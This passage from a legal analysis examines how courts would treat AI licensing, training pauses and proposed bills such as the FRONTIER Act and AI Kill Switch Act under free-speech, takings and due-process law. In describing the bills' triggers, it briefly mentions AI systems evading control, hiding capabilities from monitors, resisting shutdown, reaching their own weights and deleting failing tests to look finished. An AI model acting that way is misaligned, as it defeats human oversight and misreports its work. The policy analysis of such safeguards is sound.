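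The rule is looser when a permit does not depend on what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), Chicago required permits for park events of more than 50 people, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana received some and was denied others. The Court unanimously upheld the system and held that, because park officials were not judging the message, the city did not have to go to court to defend a refusal or bear the burden of proof there. But the ordinance listed the grounds for refusing a permit, required a decision within 28 days and made officials explain any refusal, and applicants could go to court. The Court still required definite standards and effective review by a court, so Mark and Scher go too far when they write that a content-neutral permit system needs no procedural safeguards.

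The government would want *Thomas* to govern its AI license. The Lawfare article on AI safety laws supports this position by arguing that limits on sharing weights target the weights' dangerous capabilities, not anything they express. Acme could answer that the Court was considering public parks, where someone has to keep two rallies from using the same lawn at once, and that no similar conflict arises when Acme uses its own chips.

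A closer comparison may be *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for private businesses such as adult bookstores. The police chief had 30 days to decide, but could not issue a license until health, fire and building inspectors had approved the premises, and the inspectors had no deadline. The Court struck down the licensing requirement for businesses engaged in protected expression. In the main opinion, Justice O'Connor required a prompt decision and prompt access to the courts, but would not have required the city to go to court itself. She reasoned that a business whose survival depends on a license has enough at stake to sue, unlike a theater owner seeking approval for one film. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has even more reason to sue.

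### A checklist for an AI license

| Feature of the license | If it depends on computation or security | If it depends on what a model can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for refusal | Specific enough for a judge to check | Specific, and narrow enough to pass the harder First Amendment test |
| Deadline | A fixed one; the Chicago parks had 28 days | A short one; 50 to 57 days was too long for a film |
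| Outside testers | The same deadline binds them | The same deadline binds them |
| Explanation | Written reasons for any refusal | Written reasons for any refusal |
| Who goes to court | The developer may have to sue | The agency should sue if it wants to keep blocking the model |
| Burden of proof | The developer may have to show that the refusal was unlawful | The agency must justify the refusal |
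| Court review | Effective and available without long delay | A prompt final decision |

The earlier hypothetical clause that has the Secretary of Commerce license models "that are safe" would fail this checklist if a court found a close connection between the license and speech. Acme could challenge the clause without first applying for a license, as the newspaper did in Lakewood.

The detailed clause does much better because it names the harms and requires the Secretary to find a substantial likelihood of them before refusing a license. But it gives the Secretary 60 days, longer than the wait the Court rejected in the Chicago film case, and does not mention court review. Acme would also argue that the stricter column applies because a refusal depends on what the model can explain about weapons. Congress could reduce the risk by shortening the deadline, giving one court a fixed period to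 hear appeals, and requiring the Secretary to prove the danger. The judges who ruled for Bernstein objected that the encryption rules lacked such safeguards.

A fixed pause on all training runs above 10²⁶ operations differs from a permit system because nobody applies for anything, so there is no discretion to limit and no decision to speed up. Mark and Scher warn that a moratorium comes close to a classic prior restraint. That seems too strong for a limit on computation, which does not forbid any particular information, although Acme could still challenge it under intermediate scrutiny. The warning fits better if the pause lasts until the Secretary is satisfied that training is safe, because such a pause would work like a permit system with no deadline.

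### Safeguards even if weights are not speech

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

This is sensible advice for a legislator, who must write the statute before any court has settled the question. If Congress left the safeguards out and a court later held that weights are speech, the whole licensing system could fall, perhaps while a dangerous model was awaiting review. Most of the safeguards would be useful even if weights turned out not to be speech. Clear standards and written reasons help a court notice when officials favor one company over another, which matters because the president can now fire the officials who would issue the licenses.

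The main objection is that safety tests take time. Testers may need weeks to recruit people for a laboratory trial, and more time if the first results are unclear. A regulator with 28 days might have to approve a model it did not understand or refuse one that was harmless. The worry is reasonable because the film cases concerned movies, which a reviewer can watch in two hours.

In *Freedman*, Brennan partly answered this objection. Distributors schedule films well before they open, so he suggested letting them submit a film early enough for the censors and the courts to finish before opening night. A developer could likewise file when training begins and let officials test unfinished versions during the roughly three-month training run. The agency would then need only a short final period to check the finished model. Training after the main run can change what a model does, so the early tests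 would not catch everything, and the final check would have to repeat the most important ones.

For the remaining cases, Congress could let a judge extend the deadline if the agency named an unfinished test and gave a date for the result. A court should be more willing to allow extra time before Acme releases weights than before it starts selling access, because it can switch off access later. The agency could also approve access for a limited group of customers while it finished testing the weights. But it could not hold the application until it felt ready, because a model may lose its lead over competitors within months, much as a film can miss its best season.

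## Takings and due process: what the government would owe the companies

A developer that cannot get a license requirement or a pause struck down may still seek compensation from the government for its losses by bringing a takings claim under the Fifth Amendment. If it wins, it normally gets money and the rule stays in force.

Acme would sue in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, under the Tucker Act of 1887. A judge decides such cases without a jury, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit. Another statute generally keeps that court from hearing a claim while the same plaintiff has a suit on the same facts pending elsewhere. Acme might therefore have to choose whether to sue first to end the pause or to be paid for it.

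The government can owe compensation for an order even if the order was unlawful. In July 2021, a month before the Supreme Court ended the federal eviction moratorium, landlords sued for their lost rent. The government argued that it owed them nothing because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had no power to issue the moratorium. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit sided with the landlords 2–1, because the agency had acted in good faith within its normal duties and Congress had not forbidden the order. Poist (2025) reports in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* that the dissenting judge put the possible bill at more than $50 billion, and that the government did not seek Supreme Court review by the deadline.

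If a president halted training under an overly broad reading of the Defense Production Act and a court struck the halt down, the government could likewise owe the companies compensation. But under *Darby*, an explicit prohibition in a statute can defeat a claim for compensation. For that reason, the exemption for "informational materials" could have hurt Anthropic in a suit for compensation, even though it might have helped the company get the June export order lifted.

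### Seizing property and restricting its use

The government almost always has to pay when it takes possession of property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal program meant to keep raisin prices up required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one season and 30% in the next. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay for raisins it takes just as it must pay for land. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court treated this as a physical taking, although the organizers left each day and kept nothing.

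If the Pentagon took 20,000 of Acme's chips for its own research, it would owe Acme their value or a fair rent. The government would also owe compensation for taking ownership of the company. A June 2026 post on The Volokh Conspiracy argues that seizing AI companies' stock would be a plain taking. Placing government evaluators inside Acme's laboratory looks more like *Cedar Point*, but the majority in that case said health and safety inspections are generally not takings when the government may require access as a condition of a permit. The access would have to be reasonably related to the danger, so an inspector could watch safety tests but probably could not demand an office for other government work.

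### When a regulation goes too far

An order to stop a training run restricts how a company uses its property without taking possession of it. Courts judge most restrictions on use under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). In that case, a railroad company wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of Grand Central Terminal, and the city refused because the terminal was a landmark. The Supreme Court weighed the economic impact on the owner, how much the rule upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking because the company could keep running the terminal at a profit and could transfer some of its unused building rights to other sites.

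The company had argued that the city took the whole of the airspace above the building. The Court refused to divide the property that way and looked at the entire site. Owners have disputed this point ever since, because a loss looks larger when the property is defined narrowly.

A stricter rule applies when a regulation leaves the owner nothing of value. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state banned building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a rule that wipes out all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, whatever its purpose, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already forbade the use. An owner who lost 95% of the land's value would not qualify under this rule but could still try to win under *Penn Central*. Justice Scalia added that owners of personal property,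 as opposed to land, should know that a new regulation might make it worthless. That remark would matter a great deal to Acme, because chips and model weights are personal property.

### The Lake Tahoe moratorium

The most important takings case for a temporary pause arose from a building ban at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. The lake was losing its clarity because pavement and buildings sent more runoff into the water, which fed algae. In August 1981, the regional planning agency halted nearly all building on the most sensitive land while it wrote a land-use plan. It missed its deadline and imposed a second halt that ran until April 1984, bringing the total to 32 months. About 400 people who had bought vacant lots to build houses on joined a suit claiming that a ban on all use, even a temporary one, is automatically a taking.

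Writing for a six-justice majority in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), Justice Stevens rejected that claim. He reasoned that ownership extends over time as well as space, so a court cannot isolate 32 months and treat them as a total loss. Unlike Lucas's lots under a permanent ban, land under a moratorium "will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted". Stevens also worried that if every delay were a taking, an agency would owe money whenever it took time to consider a building permit. Planners would rush, and owners would hurry to build before a plan was ready.

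These arguments apply well to AI. The time an agency spends reviewing Acme's license application would not by itself be a taking, and neither would a six-month pause while officials developed safety tests. Developers might also rush to start their largest training runs before a new rule took effect, as the Tahoe landowners might have rushed to build.

Even under *Tahoe-Sierra*, the government may owe compensation for some pauses. Stevens wrote that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", and that its length is one important factor under *Penn Central*. The Tahoe owners had given up any argument under that test, but they would probably have lost anyway, because the trial judge found that people in the area waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it.

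Acme could point out that computers, unlike land, would not recover their value when the pause ended. A Tahoe lot was as good in 1984 as in 1981, but a chip with a useful life of five years would lose more than half of it in 32 months. Acme could also cite Chief Justice Rehnquist's dissent. He counted almost six years without building, including a later period under a court order, and noted that the "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years. He compared a temporary ban to the government's taking a lease, for which it would have to pay. These points are a good reason to take the *Penn Central* factors seriously for a long pause, but a majority of the Court refused to adopt a rule that a temporary ban is automatically a taking.

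If a court does find a taking, the government must pay even if it later lifts the restriction. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), a flood destroyed a church's campground, and the county banned new buildings there. The Supreme Court held that once a rule has taken all use of a property, the government owes compensation for the period the rule was in effect, even if the rule is later repealed. The Court did not decide whether the county had taken anything. It noted that safety rules might be an exception, and a California court then ruled against the church. If Congress banned frontier training indefinitely and repealed the ban after three years, and a court found that the ban had been a taking, the government would owe compensation for those three years.

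### Goods banned for safety

The government often argues that it owes nothing when it stops people from using dangerous property. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas ban the making of alcohol without compensating a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), it let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that carried an apple tree disease. But a safety purpose does not always excuse the government from compensating owners, since nearly any regulation has some protective purpose, and *Lucas* would mean little if legislators only had to mention one.

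The bump stock cases are testing the limit. A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) declared that they were machine guns, which Congress had banned in 1986. Owners had 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Federal Circuit rejected one group's takings claim in *McCutchen v. United States* (FindLaw, 2021). It reasoned that the 1986 law had limited the owners' rights from the start, and that the owners had accepted the new rule as a valid reading of that law. The court did not decide the broader safety argument, which Judge Wallach would have relied on in his concurrence (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021).

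In 2024 the Supreme Court held that bump stocks are not machine guns and struck down the ATF rule banning them, which removed the basis of the Federal Circuit's decision. Slide Fire, the company that had dominated the market, says it destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each. On June 5, 2026, in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, Judge Smith allowed Slide Fire's claim for a physical taking to proceed, along with its claim that the rule had made its ten patents worthless. He distinguished *Tahoe-Sierra* because the ATF had not imposed the ban as a temporary pause while it decided what to do. He treated the ban as permanent even though it lasted only about five years.

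Smith's ruling is an early one by a trial judge, and Slide Fire still has to prove its losses. His application of the total-loss rule to patents could also be challenged, because the Federal Circuit has never decided whether the rule covers intangible property. Inverse Condemnation (2026), a property-law blog, notes that a federal trial court elsewhere found that a state's bump stock ban was not a taking. Still, Smith's ruling suggests that ordering Acme to delete a model's weights would be riskier for the Treasury than ordering it to stop training.

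*McCutchen* would give the government limited help in defending the first federal ban on frontier training, because no older statute forbids such training. It would help more against a company that bought its chips after Congress had passed a licensing law. Congress can also reduce the compensation it would owe by exempting existing property. Smith recounts that the 1986 law let people keep machine guns they already lawfully owned, partly to avoid a large compensation bill. An AI law could similarly let developers keep running models they released before it passed.

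### Businesses closed for a time

During the pandemic, state governors closed restaurants, gyms and many other businesses. Harvard Law School's *Covid-19 temporary business closures do not effect regulatory takings* notes that courts generally refused to order compensation, and cites a Pennsylvania decision that relied on *Tahoe-Sierra*. In *640 Tenth, LP v. Newsom* (2022), a California appeals court applied the *Penn Central* factors. According to the California Eminent Domain Report, the court accepted that the owners could not have expected such orders, which helped their case. The owners still lost because the orders were temporary and aimed to prevent serious public harm. The court compared the orders to the five-month closure of a flea market while workers cleared live munitions from the site.

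It also relied on *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), which is probably the closest precedent for a federal pause. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to mines producing metals the military needed. The order stayed in force until the summer of 1945. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines. A nationwide halt to frontier training would also idle an industry for a public purpose, and the government would not be using Acme's equipment. But the Court was especially reluctant to award compensation for wartime restrictions, and Acme would object that the country was not at war.

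Beach owners in Walton County, Florida, had more success challenging a COVID closure. The county closed all beaches, including private ones, for 29 days in the spring of 2020, and sheriff's deputies kept the owners off their own property. The trial judge found no taking because the owners had "full, unfettered, exclusive access" for the other 337 days of the year (quoted in WUSF, 2025). The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling in *Alford v. Walton County* (2025). Turley's *The Eleventh Circuit Finds that COVID Beach Closures Constituted Unconstitutional Taking* (2025) quotes the court's reasoning that the county had occupied the land and taken the owners' rights to possess it and exclude others. That made the closure a physical taking, so its short length could reduce the compensation but not excuse the county from paying. The county asked for a rehearing in December 2025 (Mealey's, *Florida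 County Seeks 11th Circuit Rehearing In COVID-Era Beach Closure Takings Case*, 2025).

*Darby*, the eviction case, also depended on physical occupation, since landlords had to keep tenants who did not pay. A regulator who wants to avoid owing compensation should therefore restrict what Acme computes and leave Acme in control of the building. If marshals locked Acme's engineers out, even for a month, Acme could cite both cases.

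### A $10 billion data center

Suppose Acme has just finished a $10 billion data center. The land, building and power supply cost $3 billion. The computers cost $7 billion and lose their value evenly over five years, or $1.4 billion a year. Acme uses half of them to train new models and half to run existing ones for customers.

If the government stops the training, Acme can rent out the half of its computers that would sit idle. Other developers will be looking for tenants at the same time, so we assume that rent recovers only 60% of the value those computers lose during the pause. Over 90 days they lose about $173 million in value and rent recovers $104 million, so Acme loses $69 million. The second permanent ban in the table also forbids running frontier models. Under that ban, we assume other users would pay $1.4 billion for the computers and $2 billion for the rest.

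| Order | What Acme can still do | Loss | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day halt to training | Run existing models; rent out the other computers | $69 million | 0.7% |
| Two-year pause on training | The same | $560 million | 5.6% |
| Permanent ban on training | The same, for the computers' whole life | $1.4 billion | 14% |
| Permanent ban on training and running frontier models | Sell everything for other uses | $6.6 billion | 66% |

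Acme would almost certainly get nothing for the 90-day halt. It would probably lose on the two-year pause too, although a judge would look harder at anything over a year. Even if no one rented the idle computers, the loss would be $1.4 billion, or 14%. Courts have turned down owners who lost a far larger share. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Los Angeles banned brickmaking in an area where houses were going up, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban even though one owner said his land had fallen in value from about $800,000 to $60,000.

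On the facts in the last row, Acme would have a serious claim under *Penn Central*, particularly if it had built the data center before anyone in Congress proposed a ban. A developer that breaks ground today can hardly claim to be surprised by regulation. The loss is still not total, so the *Lucas* rule would not apply to the data center.

Acme's lawyers would try to define the property more narrowly. Suppose Acme has spent $500 million on a half-trained model, and a permanent ban prevents anyone from finishing or using it. The weights would be worth nothing, and Acme could argue for treating them separately, as Smith did with Slide Fire's patents. The government would answer that *Penn Central* requires courts to consider the property as a whole, and would cite Scalia's remark about personal property. The government probably has the stronger position, but of Acme's arguments, this one is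 the most likely to produce a large award.

Acme's losses could greatly exceed any of these figures, because the new model might have earned far more than the equipment cost. Courts do not normally award compensation for lost business profits as such. When the army took a family's farmland for a weapons testing ground during the First World War, the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay only for the land, not for the corn-canning business the family lost.

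### Trade secrets in a license application

A license application could reveal how Acme selects data, trains its models and guards the weights. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that developers depend heavily on secrecy because trade secret law is often their only protection, and that protection ends once the secret becomes public. Copyright requires a human author, which weights lack, and patents do not cover abstract ideas.

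The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data, and the agency could use one company's data to judge a competitor's application. Whether this was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed protection for data that a company marked as secret, so using or revealing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, the law gave no such general guarantee. The Court found no taking of data submitted under the new terms, because Monsanto knew them and chose to apply.

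Congress could copy the later pesticide law and refuse to promise AI developers secrecy. Musser notes that scholars disagree about whether the government may demand that a company give up its property in exchange for a license. *Horne* sharpened the dispute by rejecting the government's comparison between selling raisins and registering a pesticide. Chief Justice Roberts wrote: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." He did not think permission to sell ordinary produce was a special benefit for which growers had to give something up. A model that could help make a pathogen is closer to the pesticide, at least for information about its dangers. Demanding Acme's plans for unrelated products would be harder to defend.

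Refusing to promise secrecy would also be unwise because publishing Acme's security plan would help thieves. A better statute would keep sensitive material confidential and let companies claim payment if officials released it. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court approved a system that sent disputes over payment to arbitration first. By contrast, according to Musser, a federal appeals court in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) struck down a Massachusetts law on disclosing tobacco ingredients because the law offered the companies no compensation. Disclosure rules are thus among the few rules that a takings claim can overturn. California's SB 53, a law on frontier model safety, avoids much of the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj points out. A company like xAI, whose claim against another California law rests partly on trade secrets, could also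 use that option.

### When Acme would get a hearing

The due process clause protects Acme even when the government owes it no compensation. Before officials deprive someone of property, they normally have to give that person notice and a fair chance to respond. A court that finds a violation can set the order aside until Acme has had its hearing.

Acme must first show that it had a legally protected interest. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin university did not renew a professor's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because he only hoped for another year and was not entitled to it. Mark and Scher infer that courts are unlikely to recognize a developer's interest in a model that does not yet exist. They advise Congress to state when an entitlement begins and to let licenses lapse unless the developer renews them.

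That advice is useful for licenses but overlooks the property Acme already owns. An order to stop a run restricts the use of Acme's computers, and courts have recognized even temporary limits on property as deprivations. For a new applicant, the right to a license depends on the statute's wording. If the Secretary "shall" grant a license unless a test shows a specified danger, Acme can claim one by passing the test. If the Secretary "may" grant licenses at will, Acme probably can't claim one, although such broad power would create the delegation problem illustrated by *Panama Refining* and the free-speech problem illustrated by *Lakewood*.

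A license can count as property for due process without being property that the government must pay for. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended a clergyman's driver's license after a child rode her bicycle into his car, because he had no insurance and did not post security for the damages. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to give him a hearing on whether he might have been at fault. It is less clear whether revoking a license can also be a taking. The Federal Circuit avoided that question this year in a case about a company's license to use radio frequencies, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States*. A government lawyer had compared the company to someone with a fishing license whose fishing grounds the Navy had taken over, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Judges Weigh Whether Spectrum Licenses Create Property Rights*.

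How much procedure the government must provide depends on three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. In that case, the government had stopped a man's disability payments without an in-person hearing. The Court held that written submissions were enough, partly because the decision relied on medical reports and the man could recover the missed payments if he won.

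The ninth-week stop order suspends Acme's work for 45 days after a model helps testers design a pathogen. Based on the data center's figures, each day costs Acme about $1.9 million in idle computing, not counting rent. Testers may misread an answer or use an unusual setup, and Acme's engineers could often spot the error quickly. If the model's weights are secure, the government would lose little by giving Acme a day or two to see the results and reply before the order takes effect. Officials have a much stronger reason to act first if Acme is about to publish the weights.

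Courts have long allowed the government to act before holding a hearing in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that inspectors could seize spoiled poultry without a hearing because people might eat it, and the owner could sue afterward. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer match for AI. The Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors immediately close a mine that posed an imminent danger, noting that the operator could get a decision on temporary relief within five days.

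The later hearing has to come soon enough to matter. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court allowed the immediate suspension but found the procedure unconstitutional because he could serve all 15 days before officials decided his case. A 45-day order against Acme would have the same defect if the agency took two months to hear the company's objections.

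A pause that Congress imposes on every developer requires no individual hearings. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a property owner claimed a right to be heard before Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. Justice Holmes rejected the claim for the Supreme Court, writing that when a rule affects so many people, their protection lies in their power over those who make it. A company could still demand a hearing on a fact particular to it, such as whether its training run had crossed the law's threshold.

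### Why economic liberty would not help much

Acme might argue that due process also protects its freedom to do business, however fair the procedure. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when it struck down a 60-hour weekly limit for bakers because the limit interfered with their freedom to make contracts. The Court abandoned this approach in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937), when it upheld a minimum wage for women. Since then it has left economic policy mostly to legislators and applied rational basis review. A fear that models could help build weapons would easily count as a legitimate reason for a license or a pause, and Congress would not have to prove that the danger was real.

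A developer that officials treat worse than its rivals could make an equal protection claim, but courts would apply the same lenient test. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip for access before it would connect a woman's house to the water supply, though it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Court let her sue because she alleged that the difference was irrational. Mark and Scher advise regulators to keep records of each developer's failures. Those failures would usually be a rational reason for treating a developer differently.

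The best remaining argument is against licenses that only protect existing businesses. Louisiana once let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets, which kept the monks of Saint Joseph Abbey from selling the ones they made. The Fifth Circuit struck the rule down in 2013 because it found no reason for it except shielding funeral directors from competition. Some other appeals courts accept such protection as a legitimate goal. An AI law that let established developers veto a newcomer's application might therefore fail in Louisiana, Mississippi or Texas, the states the Fifth Circuit covers. A law that gave established developers faster reviews because their earlier models had passed safety tests should survive anywhere.

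## How the current bills and proposals would fare in court

Most federal proposals would let officials stop a dangerous model instead of making every developer wait for a license. None has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

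### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Three sponsors from each party introduced it on July 23, and it went to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill was still in committee in early September.

Developers could start a training run without permission, but section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover training runs in progress and models that no customer has used.

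The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon that is not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. This definition should easily pass the nondelegation test, and the bill's express grant of power removes most of the problem under the major questions doctrine.

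The word "imminent" is a weaker limit than it seems, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which doesn't require the disaster itself to be near. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, the risk exists today even if nobody tries for ten years. Acme would ask a judge to read the word more strictly, but the definition would support the Secretary.

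Suppose the Secretary serves Acme with a provisional order on March 1. The Secretary must normally give Acme notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip both by explaining in writing why the danger leaves no time for them. The order requires only a "preliminary determination" and lasts at most 45 days, until April 15. Acme has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show Acme the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding for each renewal.

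This is better than the procedure in *Barry v. Barchi*, where the trainer could serve his whole suspension before anyone decided his case. But if Acme asks for a hearing on March 1 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, two-thirds of the suspension will be over.

The bill is most vulnerable on access to the courts. No judge may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, so if the provisional order expires without a final order, ordinary review is never available. The bill makes an exception for claims that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary", violates the Constitution. That exception covers a claim that section 8 as a whole violates the First Amendment, but it is a poor fit for a claim that the Secretary stopped a company because its chief executive had criticized the president, which challenges one order and not the law. Under *Webster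 v. Doe*, Congress must be clear if it wants to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims, so a judge would probably look for a way to hear this one.

The government would rely on *Yakus v. United States* (1944), which concerned price controls. Congress had sent all challenges to the price rules to one special court, which could not suspend a rule while a case was pending. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement and the convictions of beef sellers who had not been allowed to dispute the rules at trial. But those were economic rules during a world war, and a judge who thought Acme's work was partly speech would have good reason to rule that *Yakus* did not apply.

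After a final order, Acme could sue in the federal trial court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days but would have no deadline for a ruling. It could overturn the order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and in practice Acme would have to show that it was. If weights are speech and the order kept Acme from publishing them, this review process would fall short of *Freedman*'s safeguards. The constitutional risk is greatest under the weapons trigger, because officials would be judging what a model can explain.

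The bill does better on narrowness. An order may cover only certain users or uses, and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find elsewhere, but other AI models do not count as a source. In June, Anthropic defended Fable by showing that rival models could find the same software flaws. Under this bill, the Secretary could answer that the comparison was irrelevant. Anthropic would then have to rely on the phrase "not publicly available" in the weapons trigger and argue that a rival's product on open sale is publicly available.

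Few companies would try to get a quicker ruling by disobeying an order. A violation could cost $10 million a day, while Acme would lose roughly $1.9 million a day in idle computing if it obeyed. A willful violation could also mean ten years in prison.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who used the Defense Production Act for that purpose would be in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories. But whether the clause applies depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's June letter relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could cite the same rule and argue that section 8 did not apply.

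### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on the same day in July. It would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, order a shutdown.

The Secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred outside structured testing. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Interfering with a lawful shutdown also counts, as does hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitor. Because the government would rely on a past event, it would avoid much of the difficulty of proving a forecast.

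The definition of the last kind of incident, a "loss-of-control scenario", is much too broad. It covers any case in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm results. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished arguably qualifies. A court could narrow the phrase by reading it alongside the bill's examples, which include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure and getting unauthorized access to the system's own weights. The Secretary's response must also be proportionate, but a shutdown order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require it to be lifted once the problem is fixed.

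A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. It doesn't have to wait for a second order, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, but the court could use its ordinary powers to suspend the order during its review. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, after notice and a hearing.

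The Secretary's main power, to shut down a system because it resisted control, carries a low First Amendment risk because it has little to do with the system's output. Under a less noticeable provision, the Secretary can also order the suspension of an account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the service's own terms. That provision carries a high risk because companies' terms often forbid lawful speech, such as insults or political impersonation. If officials used an incident to cut off a particular critic, the critic could compare the order to the lists in *Bantam Books*.

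The bill would do little to stop training. The measures it lists would end use of a system or cut off access to it. The bill says an order "may include" those measures, which might allow others, but a court would probably want clearer wording before it let the Secretary halt a training run. The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, a model released this year would be exempt however many customers it had.

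### The 10²⁶ threshold

In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. As written, the emergency power in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the Secretary could have no such power over one of the most capable models in the world.

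Section 3(f) of the bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the threshold by regulation and requires a review at least every two years of whether an increase is warranted. Neither the bill nor the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions a power to lower it. The same clause requires thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, which could be read as permission to lower them. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide that question independently, and the word "increase" leaves little doubt that only Congress could lower the threshold.

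The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because the bill counts computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. When a model is trained on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, the bill does not expressly count the computation behind that other model. LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) lists distillation and better algorithms among the reasons that models below a threshold may come to deserve coverage. Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed California's SB 53.

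The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. At $1 an hour, it buys 1.4 × 10²⁶. The bill would therefore cover fewer models as computing got cheaper, but Homeland Security could correct for this when it makes the required annual update to the definition.

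An outdated threshold would not make the FRONTIER Act unconstitutional by itself, because the Court said in the TikTok case that the government may address only part of a problem. But Acme would have a stronger argument if its model was above the threshold and a rival's equally dangerous model was below it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs evidence that larger runs are more dangerous, and Acme could cite Kaplan's statement to argue that the size of a run is a poor guide to what the model can do. Congress could let the Under Secretary move the threshold in either direction under the existing criteria, and *Consumers' Research* suggests courts would accept the delegation.

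### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

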